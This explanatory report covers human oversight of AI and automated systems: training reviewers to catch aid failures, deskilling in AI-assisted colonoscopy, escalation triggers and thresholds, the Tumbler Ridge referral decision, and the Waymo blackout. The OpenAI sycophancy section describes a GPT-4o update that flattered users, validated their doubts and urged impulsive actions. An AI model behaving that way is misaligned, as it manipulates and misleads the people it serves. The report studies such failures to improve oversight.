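Airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers, often in a fixed form. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the society that published the study, reports that all 18 responded correctly when an emergency matched the version used in training, but that pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms.

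Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency. A pilot who knows an engine is about to fail practises only the response, which is the last of the four steps in a catch. Reviewer training can have the same gap. If a trainer announces a lesson on invented citations and then hands out a summary containing one, the trainees already know what to look for.

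A 2018 experiment at Delft University of Technology tested varied practice as a remedy. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers that was largely unfamiliar to them. They all practised engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs totalling about half an hour. Ten pilots had predictable practice, in which the experimenters told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and they flew similar runs one after another. For the other ten, the experimenters mixed the order of the failures and varied their timing, the side affected and the wind. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and the experimenters told them what it was after the first run of each pair.

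The varied group generally took longer to identify failures during practice. Both groups then flew a surprise test from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the aircraft's controls could not counter strong thrust from one side, so a pilot who slowed to land while keeping the power high would lose control. The pilots had practised with uneven thrust, but nobody had shown them how to land in this condition.

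| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average rating of how easy the failures were to understand (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |

Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air and four landed off the runway. Three of the ten added power when the aircraft stopped responding, which made the problem worse. The two groups identified the engine failure about equally fast, so the varied group's advantage probably came from understanding what the failure would do to the aircraft.

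A second surprise test is more relevant to new failures because it used a fault that neither group had practised. Shortly before the main test, the airspeed indicator began to read too low. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were equally good at handling surprises in general. The result also suggests that varied practice with engines and rudders did little to help people identify an instrument fault, although with nine usable results in each group, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

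The experiment was small, and the researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance experience. The main test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Still, a gap of nine landings to two is hard to attribute to chance. A manager who judged the courses by pilots' speed during practice would have chosen the predictable one, even though it prepared them less well for the main test.

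Nobody can practise every possible failure, so some trainers teach a general way of responding to surprise. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for pilots to use after any unexpected event, and tried it on 40 KLM volunteers. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* reports that pilots who applied it were better at tasks such as collecting information after the event. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, and NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition to benefit over time. The result is encouraging, but NLR had helped design the technique it was evaluating, and it graded pilots' behaviour in a simulator.

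### Practising with an aid that fails

Most reviewers' work is closer to monitoring an automated aid than to flying. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experience of one kind of automation error protects people against another. Twenty-four engineering students learned to run a simulated spacecraft life support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by opening the readings for tanks, flows and pressures.

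The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half of the students also saw the aid fail to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it failed.

| Failure in the test | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
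| Second missed alarm | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three quarters followed it | About three quarters followed it |

The warning alone evidently did not make most students watch for a missed alarm, but the experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning helped a little. The warned students learned almost as much from one real miss as the others had learned from training. Neither group became much good at spotting a wrong diagnosis, and students who had learned not to rely on the aid to raise an alarm still trusted the diagnoses it gave.

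Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment that found the reverse pattern. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. The monitoring result came from an exploratory analysis, and it conflicts with Muir and Moray's 1996 finding that distrust of one part of a system spreads to others.

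If the effect is as specific as these two experiments suggest, trainees need to experience a failure of each of the aid's functions. This is manageable because a system has far fewer functions than failure modes. For example, a tool that summarises contracts selects terms, restates them and cites clauses. A trainer could show a failure of each without listing every clause the tool might get wrong. No one has tested whether reviewers would then recognise other failures of the same function.

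Practice with the same kind of error can have a strong effect. In a 2010 experiment reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students use a similar simulation in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid make a mistake followed the wrong advice (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had met one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session (5%). The number of correct diagnoses in between, 5 or 20, made no significant difference to how many followed the wrong advice.

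Eleven students followed the wrong advice, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of these five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. So training reviewers to open the source document is not enough if they do it as a routine. An exercise can test whether they took the document in by asking them what it says, rather than only recording that they opened it.

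*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the older research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If that means training is useless, these experiments don't support it, because one bad experience cut the share of students who followed wrong advice by about three quarters. But some students still followed it, and they were paid participants in a session lasting a few hours, not employees who had been approving summaries for years.

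Nobody appears to have repeated the test of transfer between error types with a language model or an AI agent. The closest recent experiment is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), in which people bid money to use an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. A lower bid shows that people have become less keen on the tool in general, not that someone who has seen it invent a fact would notice when it left one out.

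General education about AI has not solved the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The trial does not show whether physicians without this training would have done worse.

### Losing the ability to work without the AI

Bainbridge warned that automation in general can erode the skills of the people who work with it. The best-known evidence that AI can do this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious patches on the live video.

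*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool was introduced, it was on for some procedures and off for others, depending on the date. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) is a relative drop of about a fifth. This appears to be the study behind the 6% drop that the International AI Safety Report mentions.

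The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall in detection rates remained. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if some of those high rates had been luck.

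In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. This complicates the explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. A simpler possible explanation is that a heavier caseload or a different mix of patients lowered detection in every procedure, with or without AI. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and after adjustment the difference between AI-assisted procedures and those before the tool arrived was not statistically significant.

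In a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues accept the result but call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and spend their attention elsewhere, which becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive conclusions.

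A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
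|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, one only 14, and the measure would miss a decline in finding smaller growths. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, reports that a three-year study at a single centre also found no decline in unaided detection, although the study's team included developers of the AI system.

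Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, so the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but got into the habit of waiting for a mark. That would be less worrying for the profession than a permanent loss of skill, but it would still be a problem for oversight, because a reviewer who waits for a mark will miss an unmarked failure however skilled she is.

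Research on pilots suggests which skills need the most practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. For a reviewer, the equivalent is working out what a correct summary should contain, rather than operating the review software.

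### A training programme

The following programme applies this evidence to people who review an AI system's summaries of supply contracts.

1. **Work without the AI.** Trainees read several contracts and write down the important terms before they see any summary.
2. **Meet a failure of each function.** Trainees review summaries that leave out a term, misstate one or cite the wrong clause, and learn after each summary what they missed. A briefing on the model's known failure patterns can accompany this step.
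3. **Practise varied cases without warning.** The trainer mixes the failures with correct summaries and changes their form. One summary omits a limit on liability, the next is correct, and another omits a renewal date that appears only in a schedule.
4. **Face a failure that the course has left out.** The final exercise includes a type of error that nobody has mentioned, such as a summary that attributes the buyer's duties to the seller.
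5. **Keep practising without the AI.** Reviewers regularly analyse some contracts unaided, and the organisation records these results separately from their work with the AI.
6. **Repeat after updates.** When the model or its instructions change, reviewers practise on summaries from the new version.

| Part of the programme | What researchers have tested | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of each function failing | Small experiments with students and a simulated aid | That reviewers of AI-written text learn in the same way |
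| Varied cases without warning | One experiment with 20 pilots | That it works for documents, and lasts |
| A failure left out of the course | Its use as a measure, in the Delft airspeed test and by Bahner and colleagues | That an organisation can get a useful measure from its own staff |
| Practice without the AI | No trial of whether it preserves detection | That it keeps reviewers searching for themselves |
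| Repetition after updates | Experiments in which an update disrupted what players had learned about an AI's errors | That retraining repairs this, and how much is enough |

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend both the practice without AI and the separate records. Mitchell and colleagues add that organisations should rotate reviewers and teach them to recognise signs of fatigue.

The fourth step tests the course. If the final exercise contained only failures that trainees had practised, a high score would not show whether they could catch new ones. As an invented example, suppose that reviewers catch 40% of the errors in summaries before the course. After it, they catch 75% of the errors they practised but still only 40% of those the course left out. The course would have worked for known failures and done nothing for the new one, but an overall score of, say, 70% would hide the difference.

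An organisation can learn more by withholding different failures from different trainees. Half the reviewers could practise with omitted terms and half with outdated ones, before all of them are tested on both. If those who practised only with outdated terms find no more omissions than people who have not taken the course, the practice did not transfer. Afterwards, the trainer teaches each half the type it did not practise, so nobody returns to work less prepared than the others.

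The result is a better measure of the course than of any one trainee, because a failure can surprise each person only once. If 10 of 20 trainees catch it, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The trainer also needs a new surprise for each group, because people talk about the exercise. If trainees reject correct summaries, that should count against the course too.

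Errors will also be far more common in the course than at work, so even a good result is likely to overstate how many failures reviewers catch on the job. Placing known errors among their daily cases gives a more realistic figure. If most trainees miss the failure that the course left out, the organisation should rely less on reviewers to catch unfamiliar errors and more on defences that don't require knowing the failure in advance, such as narrow permissions and actions that staff can reverse.

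## When should a case be escalated, and who must be able to act on it?

A reviewer who can't explain a failure, or has no power to stop it, can still limit the harm by passing the case on. An escalation path is the route by which a doubtful case reaches someone with the knowledge and power to deal with it, and a trigger is the condition that sends it there. A badly built path can fail even when someone notices the problem. In 2025, OpenAI staff noticed something worrying in two cases, and the company went ahead or held back in a way it later regretted.

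### The parts of an escalation path

Suppose the head-scan tool starts filing some findings under the wrong patient's name. A radiologist sees a report of a bleed for a patient whose scan shows none. She can correct that report, but not the ones she hasn't seen. The hospital would need to have settled seven things beforehand.

| Part | What it settles | In the head-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which cases go up | A finding that doesn't match the scan, or anything a radiologist finds strange |
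| Recipient | Who gets the case | The senior radiologist on duty, with a named deputy |
| Information sent | What the recipient sees | The scan, the tool's report, the software version and a line on what looked wrong |
| Authority | What the recipient may stop or reverse | Stop the tool's filing across the hospital and recall reports already sent |
| Time limit | How soon someone must respond | 15 minutes, after which the call goes to the deputy |
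| Waiting state | What the system does meanwhile | It holds new reports as drafts, and radiologists read the scans themselves |
| Feedback | What the person who raised the case learns | The cause and the remedy, by the next day |

An escalated case should go to one person at a time. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

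The authority to act has to match the size of the problem. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist can override one output, a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions, and a governance committee can restrict it to certain patients. If the tool handles 60 scans a day and misfiles 2% of them, waiting two weeks for the committee to meet would add about 17 misfiled reports, so somebody on duty needs the power to pause the tool. It makes sense to let more people pause a system than restart it, because a mistaken pause usually only delays work. This assumes that staff can do the work unaided and that stopping is safe, which it may not be for a car on a motorway.

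A reviewer with responsibility but no such power becomes what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only if the reviewer has the time, training, expertise and authority to act on what they find.

A system's behavior while it waits for a decision matters most when the recipient is slow to respond. A system that "fails closed" blocks the doubtful action until someone decides, while one that "fails open" goes ahead with it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend failing closed when an AI system can't establish whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. For risks that build up over a long interaction, they suggest restricting the system's actions or suspending updates to its memory.

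Feedback is easy to leave out because it comes after the case is closed. But a radiologist who never hears what happened to her last three reports has little reason to make a fourth, and she can't learn which of her suspicions were right.

### What each trigger can catch

| Trigger | Example | What it can catch | What tends to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Every contract worth over $1 million | Any case of a type that someone listed | Types that nobody listed |
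| The model's own uncertainty | The model gives its answer less than a 90% chance of being right | Errors on cases the model rates as hard | Confident errors |
| Anomaly detection | A scan from an unfamiliar scanner | Inputs or behaviour unlike those in the past | New errors on ordinary-looking cases |
| Random sample | One case in every 100 | Any common failure that the recipient can recognise | Rare failures |
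| Unexplained concern | A reviewer thinks the summaries read oddly | Failures that nobody has named | Failures that look normal |
| Complaint | A patient says the report describes somebody else | Harm that the affected person can see | Harm that the person never learns of |

A fixed rule works well when the type of case alone settles what to do. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. At that volume, staff could hardly debate each one at length. A rule is much harder to write for threats of violence, because the same words may come from a novelist or from someone planning an attack.

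Uncertainty and anomaly detection work without a list of failure modes, but they catch only failures that the system registers as unusual. The driverless car in Austin sent a request for help because its software detected an ambiguity. In Waymo's account of the earlier school bus fault, by contrast, the cars' software calculated that they should clear the road.

Random sampling can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but it is much more likely to catch common failures than rare ones. If a system handles 10,000 cases and 200 contain the same error, a 1% sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If only five cases contain the error, the chance is about 5%. The person who receives the case must still recognise the error, and random selection doesn't make that easier.

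Complaints come after the harm, and some people don't know they have anything to complain about. A patient may notice a stranger's name on her report, but a job applicant whom an AI system ranked too low sees only an ordinary rejection. Complaints still complement the other triggers because they can expose failures that look normal to everyone inside the organisation.

### When a review is worth its cost

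A simple rule sets the threshold. Escalate a case when

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that review fixes it > cost of review

In a hypothetical system that approves suppliers' invoices, a wrong approval costs $5,000, a review costs $20, and reviews fix 80% of wrong approvals. A review is worth its cost when the chance that an approval is wrong exceeds 20 ÷ (5,000 × 0.8), or 0.5%. At that threshold, reviews break even although 199 of every 200 turn out to be unnecessary.

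The calculation is easy, but it requires an estimate of the chance of error. Suppose the model gives an invoice a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The expected benefit of a review is then $4, so the invoice goes through. If the true chance is 5%, perhaps because the invoice involves a kind of fraud that is new to the model, the expected benefit is actually $200, ten times the cost of a review. Across 1,000 such invoices, the company would save $20,000 by skipping reviews but lose $200,000 that the reviews would have saved. Nothing in the system would look wrong, because it applied the rule correctly to an inaccurate estimate. Kasneci and Kasneci point to research showing that people find such misplaced confidence hard to detect.

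Random sampling can reveal that a model underestimates the chance of error. Suppose the company spends $4,000 to review 200 invoices that the model rated as having a 0.1% chance of error. If that rating is correct, reviewers should find almost no errors. If the true rate is 5%, the sample would contain about ten errors, and reviewers who catch 80% would find eight. The sample is much less likely to reveal the problem if it affects only a small group. If one in 50 of these invoices has the 5% chance of error, the sample would include about four of them and probably no errors among those four.

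Whether a review fixes an error depends partly on who reviews the case. For an unfamiliar kind of fraud, a general reviewer who costs $20 might succeed 10% of the time, and a fraud specialist who costs $100 might succeed 80% of the time. If there is a 10% chance of an error that would lose $5,000, the general reviewer prevents an expected loss of $50 and the specialist prevents $400. Sending unusual cases to the cheapest reviewer can therefore waste most of the benefit of escalating them.

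A mistaken review wastes $20, but some actions injure an innocent person. Suppose staff skip the review and freeze the supplier's account, which costs $20 to do, prevents the loss 80% of the time and costs an honest supplier $1,000 in trade. With p as the chance that the invoice is wrong, freezing is worthwhile only if

p × 5,000 × 0.8 > 20 + (1 − p) × 1,000

so p must exceed about 20%. A 5% suspicion justifies a review but not a freeze. This is a reason to build the path in stages, with a low threshold for someone to look and a higher one for drastic action.

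### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks that the update had been through. Automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing.

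OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had done well in automated evaluations and A/B tests. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered the biggest mistake to be trusting the test results over those impressions.

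The A/B test was weak evidence against the testers' concern. People tend to like flattery, so users' approval would have been high whether the update had improved the model or made it sycophantic. OpenAI also thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the sycophancy. If so, users' approval helped cause the sycophancy and was then part of OpenAI's reason for releasing the update. When a metric and a concern conflict, it helps to ask whether the metric would have looked different if the concern were right.

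The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which was possible because it still had it. The restoration took about 24 hours, and OpenAI could not take back advice that people had already received.

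OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process, which should help catch another sycophantic update. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Only the second change could help with a kind of failure that nobody has thought to test for. The testers in April could raise their concern, but no rule gave it enough weight to delay the release.

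### How much weight an unexplained concern deserves

The sycophancy case is persuasive partly because the testers were right. OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless. If a company cancelled every release that someone disliked, it could release very little.

Under the cost rule, with a $20 review and a $5,000 loss, a reviewer's hunches justify a review even if they are wrong 99 times out of 100, because each hunch is worth $40 on average. Stopping a major release costs far more than $20, so a hunch alone may not justify a veto, but it can justify a short delay and a cheap investigation. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, then had other staff compare the old and new versions' answers to the same questions. Seeing a few dozen flattering replies side by side might have shown them that what felt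 "off" was sycophancy.

Some hospitals' procedures let nurses call a rapid-response team, which treats patients who deteriorate on ordinary wards, solely because they are worried about a patient. Martha's Rule in England extends this to patients and families, who can ask for an urgent review by a different team. The caller doesn't need a diagnosis, because making one is the responding team's job.

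An organisation that reviews AI outputs can set up a similar arrangement. The reporting screen can include a box for "something seems wrong", and the recipient can first ask what the reviewer saw rather than which rule the case broke. The organisation should record how each concern turned out. If complaints about odd-sounding summaries repeatedly reveal missing clauses, it can write a fixed rule for such summaries. If one reviewer's hunches never reveal a problem, her manager can show her those results instead of telling her to stop raising concerns.

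### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred a user to the police. An automated system detected her account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. About a dozen employees had debated what to do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by The Standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about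 violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the same report, adds that management decided against alerting the police.

The victims' lawyers and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed in September 2026 by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of global affairs was involved or that public relations played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

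If the plaintiffs are right, the people with the relevant expertise lacked authority, and OpenAI should give it to them. If OpenAI is right, the staff applied faulty criteria, which OpenAI should change.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence is close, and that it would refer the same account if it found it now. The threat was thus an expected type of failure, but it took a form the criteria did not fit. The Standard quotes OpenAI as requiring a "credible or imminent" plan, whereas O'Leary's letter has "credible and imminent". The difference matters because a reviewer who must find both will refer fewer cases than one who needs only one of them.

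The police may also have known things that OpenAI's reviewers did not. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it. The lawsuit argues that the police might have recognised the need to intervene if OpenAI had contacted them. Requiring reviewers to be nearly certain before they escalate a case works badly when the recipient has the information that would settle the question.

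Banning the account enforced OpenAI's rules but did not address the danger the user might pose. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed, and the company learned of it only after the police released her name. OpenAI therefore lost track of someone its staff had considered reporting. An organisation that removes a user, closes a case or switches off a tool should ask whether the risk could continue without its knowledge.

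Nobody can know whether a referral to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge the following February. The government of British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, asserts that one phone call could have prevented it (Owen, 2026). A coroner's inquest will examine, among other things, how AI companies and other online platforms share information with the police (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

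### False alarms and privacy

Planned attacks are so rare that even a very accurate check is likely to flag mostly harmless people. As an invented example, suppose that ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. An automated check flags nine of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. If human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep eight of the nine real threats, the police receive about 108 names, and about 100 of them belong to people who weren't planning an attack.

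Whether 100 false alarms are acceptable for the sake of eight real warnings depends on what the police do with them. Officers who check their own records first may disturb nobody, but armed officers at the door could terrify a teenager who had been writing a horror story. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims. Edelson cited the remark to criticise the company. The concern is still reasonable, but it is more relevant to how the police should respond than to whether they should know.

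The privacy objection applies even if every officer behaves well. People discuss fears, fantasies and illnesses with chatbots. If they expect strangers to read those conversations and pass some to the police, they may stop, and some who stop will be people in distress whom a conversation might have steered towards help. Wider referral could then reduce the number of warning signs that anyone sees. The dispute over Tumbler Ridge has not shown how many people would change their behaviour.

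Staged review answers part of the objection. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI describes a process in which software flags an account and trained staff with limited access to user data read the conversation in context. They send the more serious cases for deeper investigation, with help from mental health experts on the difficult ones, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. Users can appeal a ban. But in this description, OpenAI gives no deadline for the investigation and does not say whether a user can keep using a flagged account in the meantime.

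Cases can also be escalated to people other than the police. When OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the company may notify the parent, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. A parent can do things that a police officer can't, and the message reveals less about the teenager. But notifying the parent would be a poor choice if the parent were the intended victim, so the escalation process needs more than one possible recipient and someone able to choose between them.

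The question of who should set the threshold remains open. A company that sets its own risks embarrassment if a referral becomes public, but most of the harm from a missed referral falls on people outside the company. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from the product. Fortune (2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for reporting. Some laws already require AI companies to report serious incidents, but a duty to warn of violence that has not happened would be harder to define. A legal threshold would give reviewers a reason to refer a case that their managers would rather keep quiet. But the next threat may not fit a fixed rule, so reviewers would still need permission to refer cases that worry them for reasons the law did not list.

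## What can be done when there are more cases than people can review?

An escalation path with sensible triggers and capable people can still fail because too many cases arrive at once. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 with the remote assistants who handle requests from Waymo's driverless cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its cars were first on the road, and they had worked during smaller outages.

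Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted the company's chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

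The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 Waymo cars that entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The count includes cars caught in ordinary congestion, so not all of the stops were at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a March 2026 hearing, but it appears to have treated each stop as a different car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and somebody had to retrieve it at least 63 times. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

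SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency director told the hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The same surge therefore caused the cars' route to a person at Waymo and the city's backup route to fail at the same time.

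Lurie got through by contacting the chief executive. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), he said that Waymo responded well once the city had told it about the problems, but that the city needed a direct line and a more proactive company. Waymo apologised at the hearing. It said it had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. It also said the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems.

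Waymo expected traffic signals to go dark sometimes. Its cars had a rule for dark signals, and its assistants knew how to respond when a car sent a query about one. But Waymo had not prepared for so many cars to send that query at the same time.

### Why a shared cause breaks the path

Waymo bases its staffing partly on projected trips and mileage and on data about requests for help by city and time of day, according to its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Such forecasts work well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry or a burst pipe, because these small events average out over a whole fleet. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars running the same software encounter the same problem within minutes.

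SFCTA says that Waymo declined at the hearing to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. But two weeks earlier, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had given worldwide totals, which work out to about one assistant on duty for every 43 cars. Waymo has not published how many requests arrived during the blackout or how long they waited, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. The cars normally send 20 a minute, so the company seems to have twice the staff it needs. If the cars send questions independently, more than 40 would arrive in the same minute only about once a month, and the assistants would usually catch up within a minute or two.

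Then a blackout raises the rate to 120 questions a minute for ten minutes:

questions received = 120 × 10 = 1,200

questions answered = 40 × 10 = 400

questions waiting = 1,200 − 400 = 800

wait for the last car = 800 ÷ 40 = 20 minutes

When questions fall back to 20 a minute, the assistants are still answering 40 a minute, so the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear. A car that sends an unrelated question half an hour after the surge ends still has 200 others ahead of it and waits five minutes.

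A faster response keeps the queue shorter, because each minute of the surge adds 80 cars to the queue and two minutes to the wait. If someone noticed the surge and ended it after three minutes, for instance by taking cars off the road, the queue would peak at 240 cars and the longest wait would be six minutes. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service.

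Real delays can exceed this estimate. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a scholar of automated driving law, observes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars before the rest can move. That order is hard to arrange if the system treats each car as independent. Smith was speculating about the cause before Waymo published its account, but correctly suspected that requests had exceeded the company's capacity to answer them.

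The same problem can arise wherever many cases depend on one model. If a hospital changes the settings on its scanners and the head-scan tool becomes uncertain about every image, the radiologists will receive as many doubtful cases in a morning as they usually get in a week.

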